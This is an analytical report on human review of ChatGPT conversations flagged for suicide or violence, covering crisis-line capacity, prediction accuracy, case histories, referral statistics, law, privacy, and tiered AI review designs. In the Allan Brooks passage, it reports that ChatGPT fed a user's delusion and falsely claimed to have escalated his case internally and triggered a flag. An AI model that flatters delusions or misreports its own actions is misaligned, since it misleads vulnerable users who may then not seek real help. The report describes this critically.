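Demand for 988 has kept growing. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that monthly contacts have often approached or passed 700,000 since late 2025, or about 160,000 a week. Nobody seems to have a current count of counselors. California Healthline's *988-Hotline Counselors Air Concerns* gave an estimate of 10,000 to 11,000 about a year and a half after the July 2022 launch, and GAO says changes in the total workforce are unknown because the centers are independent. In a 2025 survey reported in *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide &amp; Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026), 71 percent of the leaders who answered the question called their center understaffed,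 and 89 percent had difficulty getting the resources to hire.

An estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, 11 times the number of contacts 988 receives weekly. These users live all over the world, but if 9 percent of them are American, referring those Americans to 988 would double its volume. Referring all 13.6 million weekly flags from a detector with 99 percent specificity, without human review, would produce about 85 times as many cases as 988 handles. Human review would spare crisis lines many false alarms, but the true cases alone would still be too many for them to handle.

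The Veterans Crisis Line has better staffing data, which give a rough idea of the workforce needed. It had 1,149 responders in April 2026 and received about 1.27 million contacts in the year to September 2025, or about 21 per responder each week. At that rate, handling 1.8 million contacts a week would take about 84,000 responders, compared with the 10,000 reviewers needed to read the same people's conversations. Talking to someone usually takes longer than reading about them, and a line that answers within seconds has to pay people to be available.

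In practice, most referrals would not become contacts. ChatGPT already suggests helplines, and many people ignore the suggestion. If one in ten of the 1.8 million followed it each week, crisis lines worldwide would get 180,000 weekly contacts from them, more than 988 receives in total. Cases could also go to mobile crisis teams, but these were available statewide in only 34 states in 2024, according to KFF. Alerting a relative or friend, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature does, adds no work for crisis lines unless that person calls one for advice, but the person may not know what to do.

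### Why a correct reading is not a forecast

Cerebral's specialists decided whether a message deserved attention, which is far easier than predicting whether a patient will attempt suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) summarizes the research on such predictions. In one meta-analysis of psychiatric patients, 5.5 percent of those classified as high-risk died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. The classification identified a group at higher risk, but most of that group did not die by suicide, and 44 percent of the patients who did had not been classified as high-risk.

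Clinicians who know their patients don't do much better. In another meta-analysis, clinicians had judged 70 percent of the people who harmed themselves after leaving hospital not to be at risk. About 80 percent of those they judged to be at high risk did not harm themselves.

Teismann and colleagues blame mainly the rarity of suicide, the same problem that makes most flags wrong. Bayes' rule puts it in a formula:

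odds after a positive result = odds before × likelihood ratio

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and found *likelihood ratios* of about 6.5 to 10, meaning that a positive result was about 6.5 to 10 times as common among people who went on to attempt suicide or die by it as among people who didn't. Of patients treated for self-harm, 16 percent harm themselves again within a year. With a ratio of 10, a positive result predicting that one of these patients will do so would be right 66 percent of the time. A positive result predicting suicide in the general population would be right 0.1 percent of the time. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires and not accurate enough to decide who gets treatment.

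Deaths are even harder to predict over shorter periods, because fewer occur. Teismann and colleagues calculated that, for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, each correct prediction comes with about 77 false alarms over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a single day. The one-day figure is a rough estimate. A chat reviewer deciding whether someone will die tonight has to make this kind of short-term prediction, usually without a medical history.

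But rarity can't be the only obstacle. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted which of 131 patients would injure themselves without suicidal intent after treatment. Nearly half of those with follow-up data did, yet the clinicians were right only 63 percent of the time. People's intentions also change quickly. Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which 11 to 17 percent of people reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt, and about half or more of suicidal people tell nobody. Reviewers would find no warning in those cases, however well they read the chats.

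A reviewer can read a conversation correctly and still be wrong about what happens next. According to the Government Accountability Office, about 5.7 million people in the United States reported planning or attempting suicide in 2024, and just over 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023. Even if all the deaths in a year came from a group that size, more than 99 percent of the group would survive the year.

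Review can still be useful. Teismann and colleagues argue that clinicians should respond to how severe a person's suicidal thoughts are now and what that person needs, just as doctors investigate chest pain without first predicting a heart attack. On that view, a reviewer is right to flag a user with a suicide plan even if he would have survived anyway, because he needed help. The British guidelines they cite advise against using low, medium and high risk categories to decide who gets treatment. A chat company could still use categories to decide whose conversations to read first, but it would be hard to justify offering no help to anyone ranked low.

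Needs are also hard to judge from a transcript because a reviewer can't ask the person questions, no matter how long they spend reading the messages. A clinician can ask a patient to explain how the crisis came about, which usually takes about ten minutes.

### Contact that nobody asked for

Crisis lines seem to help people who contact them. In a government survey of 437 adults who had used 988, about 98 percent said it had helped and 88 percent said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). These figures are likely too favorable because the survey could not include people who had died and probably missed those who wanted nothing more to do with the service. Better evidence comes from a study that found 11 percent fewer suicides among people aged 15 to 34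 than earlier trends predicted, with larger reductions in the ten states where calls had grown most. Other crisis services expanded at the same time, so 988 may not account for the whole reduction.

But those people chose to get in touch. A call to a parent may come as a surprise, and so may a *welfare check*, in which police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. Benefits that depend on cooperation may not carry over. For example, two-thirds of the surveyed callers had worked out a safety plan with a counselor, and they were more likely than the rest to say the call had helped.

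The case for intervening without consent is strongest when a person has already taken an overdose. The texter whom emergency services found in 2017 might have died if Crisis Text Line had waited for permission. The benefit of a visit is much less certain when the person hasn't yet acted, because responders can't tell which of many people with a plan will carry it out.

Crisis Text Line treats emergency visits as a last resort. According to *Text Psychometrics*, counselors ask about suicidal thoughts, a plan, the means and the timing, in that order. A supervisor may call emergency services only if the person is in immediate danger and the counselor can't calm the situation or work out a safety plan with them. A chat reviewer who calls the police after reading a transcript skips the step in which a human counselor tries to help.

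Fear of such visits may also keep people from seeking help. CrisisCrowd's report on a 2023 survey of crisis counselors recommended national standards for when 988 centers call 911, so that people know what to expect, and suggested that this could make 988 feel safer in many communities. This gives reason to suspect that fear deters people, but it doesn't measure how many. Even a small effect would matter for ChatGPT. If 1 percent of the 1.8 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week stopped writing about it for fear of the police, reviewers would miss 18,000 people a week. Some might tell a friend instead, but others might tell nobody.

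None of this evidence compares people who received a welfare check with similar people who didn't, so it can't show whether such checks save more lives than they endanger. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that 988 centers lack data on what happens to people after a conversation ends, so crisis lines can't easily find out either. A chatbot company could at least test milder kinds of contact. When it's unclear whether users are in danger, the company could have ChatGPT randomly show them a helpline number or offer to connect them with a counselor, then ask both groups a week later how they are and whether they got help.

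## Reports from inside AI companies

Researchers have counted the mistakes that hospitals and crisis lines make, but no AI company is known to have let outsiders count the mistakes made by the people who read its users' chats. Most public information about this work comes from former employees, leaked documents, lawsuits and police files, and nearly all of it concerns OpenAI. Former employees who talk to reporters may be the unhappy ones, lawyers choose facts that help their clients, and OpenAI has an interest in publicizing its successes.

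### A backlog of months

The fullest account is an investigation published in autumn 2026 by the Observer, a British newspaper, and its owner, Tortoise Media. The article, also published by Pulitzer Center, opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. A former OpenAI investigator described a backlog of months. Sources said the team had between 12 and 60 people, with nobody on duty for part of the day or night. One teenager's chats took a week to go through, and the date of a planned attack had passed before anyone read them.

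These are personal accounts, and OpenAI's public descriptions of its process give no team size or backlog to compare them with. The estimates may differ because some sources counted only the investigators who handle the most serious cases while others counted everyone who reads flags, or because the team grew. Even the highest estimate is a very small team for a service with about a billion users.

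At ten minutes a flag, sixty people could read 10,800 flags a week. The example detector with 99.9 percent specificity would raise 2.8 million a week for suicidal planning alone, and one week of those flags would take sixty people five years to read. Since the backlog is only months long, OpenAI must send this team far fewer flags. Its software may be much stricter about what it flags than the example detector, in which case it would miss more cases unless it is also much better at recognizing danger. Or it may handle most flags without a person, in which case "reviewed by trained people" would describe only a small part of what the software finds.

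The lack of night cover is harder to explain by the team's size alone. If each person reads for thirty hours a week, it takes 5.6 people to keep one reading around the clock. Twelve people could just about keep two on duty day and night if nobody was ill or on holiday. But if the next case in line is months old, a night shift does little good unless the software can move that night's urgent cases to the front.

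The investigator's account and OpenAI's promise to review trusted-contact notices in under an hour could both be true if those notices have their own queue, or if the investigator left before the feature started in May 2026.

### Flags that nobody seems to have read

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted his family. There is no public sign that a human reviewer at OpenAI read any of his chats.

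In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, that doesn't explain why no person contacted him after hundreds of flags.

A New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, offers a likely explanation. It reports that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. If that was true while Raine was writing, the software may have scored his messages with no process for sending them to a human reviewer. By his parents' account, the detector worked but the overall process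 failed, so a more sensitive detector would have made no difference.

For nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), when Brooks realized that this was false, he wanted to report it to OpenAI and asked for a review. ChatGPT falsely promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now." When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT insisted that it was and added, also falsely, that his distress automatically triggered an internal flag.

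Such a promise can do harm, because a user who thinks help is coming may not look for it elsewhere. The company also loses a valuable signal, because users who ask for a person save software from having to guess which conversations need one. Some would ask as a joke or out of curiosity, but the precision of these requests could still be much higher than the example detector's 12 percent.

Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This is good evidence that the company had software that could detect the problem. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was running those tools on live conversations at the time, or that a reviewer had the chance to see a flag.

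Brooks's transcripts run to more than a million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours, or over two weeks for someone who reads thirty hours a week. That makes the week spent on the teenager's chats quite plausible, and a handful of such cases could occupy a small team, delaying review of shorter ones. A reviewer could decide much sooner that Brooks needed help, but finding out how the delusion began, or whether he had mentioned hurting anyone, might require reading most of the transcripts.

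### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not telling the police.

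OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause, especially to young people and their families.

More reviewers would not have helped here. The software found the account, and about a dozen people considered it, far more than could consider an ordinary flag. They disagreed about what to do, and the outcome depended on the threshold and on who had authority to decide.

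Management may have been right in June that no attack was imminent, since the shooting happened about eight months after the messages. But a rule that requires imminent danger will usually lead a company to wait when a user might act months later, and if the company has banned that user, reviewers may not get another chance to assess them.

Whether a looser rule would have been better depends on how many other users describe similar scenarios and never hurt anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI bans 5,000 people a year over violent conversations and that one of them later attacks someone. Reporting all 5,000 to the police would mean reporting 4,999 people who were not going to attack anyone. If reviewers could narrow the group to 50 and still include the attacker, reporting all 50 would be much easier to justify. Only OpenAI knows how many people it bans for this reason, and it may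 not know what most of them did afterward.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge what the employees saw. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history. Families affected by the shooting had already sued there, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

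Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University, and the alleged shooter had discussed a mass shooting with ChatGPT. Victims' families and the state of Florida have sued OpenAI, which says it was not responsible. Reporting hasn't established whether the software flagged him or whether anyone read what he wrote, so the case isn't evidence about reviewers in particular.

### A report that led to an arrest

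In Florida, a referral by OpenAI led to a conviction. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes the case from police and court documents. Starting in March 2026, Darren Zhou repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the police in Palm Beach County in May.

The local police used the FBI's information to identify the woman. They learned that she had been receiving anonymous text messages from Zhou since the couple broke up, and arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and the court gave him eight years of probation. The conviction doesn't prove he would have killed her, but he was already stalking her, and the report plausibly prevented worse harm.

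A reviewer at OpenAI could read about Zhou's plans but couldn't see the texts on the woman's phone, and she didn't have his conversations with ChatGPT. The police had both, and they wrote that the ChatGPT messages made the threats more credible. This is an argument for referring some cases before reviewers are sure, since the police can check facts that reviewers can't.

Zhou started writing about his plans in March, and the police heard about them in May. It's unclear from the documents described in the press when the software first flagged him, how long it took for someone to read the flagged material, or how long the FBI took. If he had planned to attack in March, the same process might have been as late as it was for the teenager.

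Rijo notes that OpenAI cited a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach when it announced its recent referrals, and this is probably that case. The other case it cited was the arrest of the Brazilian farmer. Waldvogel and De Vynck, citing the BBC, write that the farmer wanted someone to kill both him and his son. If so, he was suicidal as well as a suspect, and a reviewer might have wanted to involve both a mental health team and the police.

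### How many people OpenAI reports

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI had been making 15 to 30 police referrals a year. Employees had raised alarms internally about the company's failure to report violent conversations, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), which dates the Journal's story to 2 May. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson still declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users the company had reported. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September.

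OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page adds counts for other kinds of contact with the authorities.

| Kind of contact | Period | Number | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police referrals, Wall Street Journal figure | One year | 15–30 | Less than 1 |
| Police referrals, OpenAI figure | July–September 2026 | Over 200 | 15 |
| Child-safety reports by OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 4,900 |
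| Government requests for content | January–June 2026 | 146 | 6 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 | 1 |

At the latest rate, OpenAI would make about 800 police referrals a year, 27 to 53 times the Journal's figure. User growth can't explain much of the difference, since weekly users increased by only about 70 percent between August 2025 and September 2026.

The looser criteria are a more likely cause. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI stopped requiring a user to specify a target, a means and a time before it would call the police, so it may be reporting weaker cases, which would raise the count. Better detection and a bigger team could also have produced the rise, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to separate these causes.

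OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't show how many concerned a real danger, but police findings could. Suppose that 20 of 25 referrals a year concerned a real danger under the old rules, and 400 of 800 do under the new ones. The share of correct referrals has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but the police now hear about 20 times as many dangerous people. They also visit 400 people a year who are not dangerous, up from five. Someone who cares mostly about missed attacks would prefer the new rules, but someone who worries about armed police at a teenager's door might not.

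OpenAI makes over 300 times as many child-safety reports a week as police referrals, which shows that it can report at a much larger scale. But child-safety reports usually require a different kind of judgment. Software can recognize a known abuse image by its digital fingerprint, and possessing such an image is illegal. With a violent conversation, someone has to work out what the user intends to do.

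### Does any law require human review?

No current US or EU law appears to require AI companies in general to have a person read chats that software flags for suicidal or violent plans. AI Law Wiki, a weak source, wrote in May 2026 that chatbot companies have no clear legal duty even to report planned violence.

Other legal duties are similar. US companies must report child sexual abuse material they know about, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. California therapists have had a duty to protect people their patients seriously threaten since the state's supreme court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents* in 1976. That duty is based on the therapist-patient relationship, and it is uncertain whether courts would extend it to a company whose software talks to a billion people.

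Newer laws in New York and California require operators of AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis service. Software can do that by showing a helpline number, so a company can comply without hiring reviewers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. OpenAI reports on its moderation under the act, for example in its *Transparency Report 2025*, but lawyers could dispute whether a private chat counts as hosted content. Suicidal thoughts are not a crime, so the duty would usually not cover them. EU privacy law also gives people a right to human involvement in some automated decisions that seriously affect them. That right might help a user whose account was closed by software in error,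 but not a user whose suicidal messages no person read.

A company that has to act once it becomes aware of a danger can have a reason not to look. If a reviewer reads about a planned attack, the company may have to act and can later be sued for acting badly, but if the message stays in the backlog, its lawyers can say that nobody knew. The Raine case suggests that this defense is risky, because Raine's parents argue that the software's flags were enough to make the company aware. If courts agree, companies will have to answer for their unread flags. They could respond by hiring more reviewers, which would clearly help users, or by raising fewer flags or referring more people to the police, which might not.

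### The privacy cost

Human review also takes privacy from people who are in no danger, because strangers read what they wrote. The clearest evidence comes from Project Lily, the training work that Cox uncovered. OpenAI removes identifying details before contractors read the chats but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

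Removing names is a poor way to anonymize intimate conversations. A woman who describes her divorce, her daughter's illness and the small town where she teaches may be recognizable to anyone who lives there. But removing more identifying information makes it harder to help someone in danger. If a contractor reads that someone plans to die tonight and the company can't trace the chat to an account, nobody can contact that person.

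Some of the project's reviewers were removed for using AI in their work. This is a privacy risk because a contractor who pastes a chat into another company's chatbot shares it with that company. It also makes accuracy harder to measure, because the methods for estimating how often software is wrong treat the human label as correct. If the label secretly comes from an AI, that AI and the software may make the same mistakes, and the software will then look more accurate than it is.

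Many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police. Half a year later, after Tumbler Ridge, the company faced anger for not alerting them. The two complaints are compatible, since people may want the company to report a future killer without wanting it to read their own chats. But reviewers can't find a future killer without reading some other users' chats.

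Chats also reach courts mostly by routes other than company reports. The Washington Post found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Michael Price, a lawyer at a US association of criminal defense lawyers, told the newspaper that in criminal cases the user has often agreed to let the police look at their phone. In a civil case, lawyers for social media companies obtained a teenager's intimate ChatGPT conversations after he sued over addiction and mental health problems. A federal judge in New York ruled that a man's conversations with Claude about his legal defense were not protected as conversations with a lawyer would be. A user who fears exposure in court has reason to hold back even if no reviewer ever sees the chat.

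It is less clear whether people do hold back. A student's ChatGPT messages helped convict him, and his lawyer described such chats as thoughts that people "don't believe anybody else is going to see." This suggests that people are open partly because they don't expect anyone to read what they write.

Two studies give some support to that idea. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles related to terrorism after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Lucas's study is closer to a chatbot user's situation, but its participants faced no risk that anyone would call the police. Penney's involved a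 real fear of being watched, but it measured what people read, not what they confided.

Some people probably reveal less when they expect a human reader, but it is unknown how many would do so with ChatGPT. OpenAI could have looked for a change around its August 2025 disclosure. Two months later, it published an estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, but gave no comparable figure from before the disclosure. A fall in that share would be ambiguous, because fewer people might be in danger or more of them might be hiding it.

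### Why the known cases give no failure rate

The known cases don't establish that human review mostly fails, because missed threats are more likely to become public than successful interventions. A missed killer makes the news, and the parents of a dead teenager may sue. If a reviewer alerts a mother and her son gets through the night, the family has good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI described only two of its 200 referrals, so the public doesn't know what happened in about 99 percent of them, including whether any saved a life or sent police to someone writing fiction.

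The number of failures alone doesn't give a failure rate either. Suppose ten missed cases become public in a year, and only one miss in twenty ever does, so there were 200 misses in total. The failure rate would be about 1 percent if reviewers and software handled 20,000 other dangerous cases correctly, but 50 percent if they handled only 200 correctly. The public would see the same ten cases either way. OpenAI has published neither its total number of flags nor how many of them reviewers confirmed.

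Investigators could learn more by starting with deaths. For example, they could take 100 suicides by ChatGPT users from coroners' files and ask OpenAI how many of those users its software had flagged, how many of their cases a person had reviewed, and how long each flag had waited. If the software had flagged 60 of the 100, the share for all such deaths would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. The answers would also show at which stages the process missed cases, which the lawsuits reveal only one death at a time.

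Even these figures would make review look worse than it is, because the coroners' files would not include the people it saved. Suppose 100 users would die without help, the software flags 80 of them, and reviewers save half of those 80. Of the 60 who die, 40 had been flagged, so the software would seem to have caught 67 percent when it caught 80 percent. To correct for this, OpenAI would have to add back the 40 survivors, but it can't tell from its records which of the people it helped would otherwise have died.

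## Tiered and AI-assisted designs and what each misses

Reading every flag for suicidal planning would take 75,600 people, so most practical designs give more of the work to software. These designs all save reading time, but they fail different people. Reviewers may read only the cases that AI ranks highest, or decide from AI summaries. AI may make the decisions while people audit a sample. The chatbot may respond to the danger directly by offering a helpline or a chosen contact, and a company may let its staff see only aggregate patterns.

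### Adding a second AI stage

The example detector misses 180,000 of the 1.8 million users in danger each week, so reviewers won't find them even if they read every flag. If reviewers recognize 85 percent of the true cases they read, they find 1.38 million people, or about 77 percent of those in danger.

In a *tiered* design, each stage passes only some cases to the next. Suppose a slower, more careful AI rereads the detector's 13.6 million weekly flags and keeps 90 percent of the true cases and 5 percent of the false ones.

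1.62 million × 0.90 = 1.46 million true cases

11.98 million × 0.05 = 0.60 million false ones

Reviewers now get 2.06 million cases a week, which takes about 11,400 people to review. Precision rises from 12 to 71 percent, but every stage misses some true cases.

| Stage | True cases left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All users in danger | 1,800,000 | – |
| Detector flags them | 1,620,000 | 180,000 |
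| Second AI keeps them | 1,458,000 | 162,000 |
| Reviewers recognize them | 1,239,000 | 219,000 |

The sensitivities of the three stages multiply, so the full chain catches 69 percent of true cases (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85). It misses the other 31 percent, or 561,000 people a week, even though no single stage misses more than 15 percent of the true cases that reach it.

That comparison assumes that reviewers do equally well with both queues, which is doubtful because people miss more when true cases are rare. In the signal detection model used earlier, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tries to be right as often as possible catches half of the true cases at 12 percent precision and 93 percent at 71 percent precision. Reviewers would then find 1.35 million people with the second AI and 0.81 million without it, even though the second AI discards 162,000 true cases. The real gain would probably be smaller,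 because both AI systems wrongly flagged the harmless conversations left in the queue, and people may find them hard to judge too.

### When stages share blind spots

Multiplying sensitivities is correct only if the stages make independent mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same people. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, then

share that both catch = s₁s₂ + ρ√(s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂))

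where ρ is the correlation between their results. With two AI systems that each catch 90 percent of all true cases, ρ is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same people. The effect depends on how the company combines them.

| Rule for passing a case on | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag it | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Either may flag it | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |

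When the detector and the second AI must both flag a case, making the same mistakes reduces the total loss, because the second AI drops fewer of the cases the detector caught. If their mistakes were identical (ρ = 1), the whole chain, including reviewers, would catch 77 percent of cases instead of 69. But a company that adds a second AI as a backup wants it to find the 180,000 people the detector missed. It would find 162,000 of them if the two AIs' mistakes were independent, and none if they were identical. Using an AI with identical mistakes to audit the detector would be worse still, because the audit would wrongly show that the detector misses no one.

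A company needs more reviewers when its second AI repeats the detector's false alarms. The second AI might wrongly keep 5 percent of ordinary harmless conversations but half of the harmless ones that the detector has already flagged, such as those with grim song lyrics. Reviewers would then get 7.45 million cases, and the team would grow from 11,400 to 41,400. The company therefore has to test the second AI on conversations that the detector flagged, not on random traffic.

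Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, can give users crisis numbers itself, and a separate detector shows a crisis banner when it finds signs of suicide risk or self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations from consenting users. An AI judge checked them for risk, and psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the detector had not. They confirmed 80 cases that the detector had missed. In 77 of them, Ash had given crisis resources anyway, so the chatbot and the detector had different blind spots. The other three cases involved self-harm but not suicide.

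One user had made up a code of shapes and colors to describe their suicidal thoughts and how close they were to acting on them. The detector missed later messages that used only the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly.

Nobody checked the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not select, so any case that both the judge and the detector missed counted as safe. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, call their failure rate a lower bound for this reason. Reading 600 of those conversations would have taken little work, and finding no missed cases among them would have suggested at most about 96 in all 19,200.

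Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with correct answers. In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026), pairs of language models agreed on whether a diary entry contained a delusion 84 to 86 percent of the time. Two models that were each right 90 percent of the time and made independent mistakes would agree 82 percent of the time, but two less accurate models could agree just as often if they shared many of their mistakes. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish between these cases.

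### Reading only the top of the queue

Even 11,400 reviewers may be more than a company will hire. If AI ranks the 2.06 million remaining cases and people read only the top 1 percent, about 114 reviewers are enough, but the other 99 percent go unread. Even if all 20,600 cases they read involved users in danger, reviewers would see only about 1 percent of the users in danger. Sixty people, the highest estimate of the size of OpenAI's team, could read roughly the top half percent.

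Ranking could still be worthwhile if it put the few people in the most immediate danger near the top. Suppose 10,000 of the 1.8 million will attempt suicide this week, and 8,100 of them remain in the queue after both AI stages. If the ranking put half of those in the top 1 percent, 114 reviewers would read about 4,000 of their conversations. If it ranked them no higher than other people with suicidal plans, reviewers would read only about 100. Research on predicting suicide gives little reason to expect the better result over a single week.

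AI ranking is easier to justify when the content itself is the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering approved organizations software that helps them prioritize possible child abuse images for human review, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). A reviewer who opens an image can usually tell what it shows. In suicidal conversations, though, AI may rank severe wording above a calm question from someone who has already made up their mind.

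### How well language models detect danger

Current models rarely miss a plain statement that a user is in danger. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each opened with a disclosure such as "I have thought about killing myself," and the first reply recommended outside help 99.7 percent of the time, so sensitivity to such wording must be close to 100 percent. But every scripted user was in danger, so the test did not measure false alarms.

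Distress is harder to recognize when it is expressed less directly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by clinicians and crisis counselors. The median model met 82.5 percent of the criteria for recognizing the crisis, the best met 93.3 percent, and the worst met 20.2 percent. These scores are for replies and are not detection rates, so a model could lose points for style after noticing the danger. Clinicians agreed with one another on 75.1 percent of the recognition judgments, partly because they differed on whether a reply has to name the distress.

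Tests by Mpathic, a company that works with clinicians, show the same pattern. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that across 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. All the models did worse on eating disorders, where a warning sign can look like ordinary talk of dieting or fitness. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* also reports progress on suicidal thoughts but continued trouble with most other conditions.

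Delusions are harder to detect than plain suicidal statements because people disagree about what counts as a delusion. The AI detector in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for user messages that endorsed a delusion. It had 80 percent sensitivity and 67 percent precision when compared with the majority view of three human raters. The raters themselves agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53.

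*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports better results, with a sensitivity of 88 percent and a precision of 94 percent, but it tested its detector on Reddit posts. The labels came from the forum where each post appeared, and two people who checked 100 posts agreed with 80 percent of the labels. The published results imply a specificity of about 98 percent. If the detector did equally well on ChatGPT, where about 0.01 percent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, roughly one flag in 200 would be correct.

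*The Dynamics of Delusion* used a detector instructed to exclude stories, jokes and hypothetical statements. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also make the detector miss a user who expresses a real belief or plan through a character in role play.

Researchers have tested detectors less in languages other than English. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) is a benchmark for suicide risk in Chinese group chats, but DistressBench and the study by Nepal and colleagues used only English. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in another language, so a detector could do well on both tests and still miss many users in distress.

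### What a summary leaves out

Another way to save time is to have AI summarize each flagged conversation. If this let reviewers decide in two minutes instead of ten, about 15,100 of them could handle all 13.6 million flags. But if the summaries left out the decisive line in 5 percent of true cases, reviewers would have no fair chance of recognizing that 81,000 people each week were in danger.

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in *Remembering Is Not Enough*. A language model extracted facts about users from long chat histories, and two people judged 83.6 percent of the facts faithful to the original. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, a summary of ten facts would be entirely faithful only 17 percent of the time. However, the two judges often disagreed, and the model, Llama 3.3, is much weaker than the best current ones.

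OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes *safety summaries*, which OpenAI already uses to help ChatGPT notice danger that builds up across conversations. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT uses a note only when it bears on a serious safety concern. If a man wrote on Monday about hurting a former colleague and asked in a new chat on Thursday when an office car park empties, a note about Monday's chat could change how ChatGPT answers.

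In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI concluded that they were generally accurate. If raters gave whole-number scores from one to five, between 17 and 66 percent of the evaluations scored below 5 for factuality. The share would be 17 percent if all of those scored 1, and 66 percent if they all scored 4. Neither score clearly measures omissions, because a note can be true and relevant but still omit the most important sentence.

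The notes seem to help ChatGPT respond more safely. In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others, but it did not give the starting rates. A 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent, which leaves 70 percent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90 percent, which leaves 10 percent unsafe.

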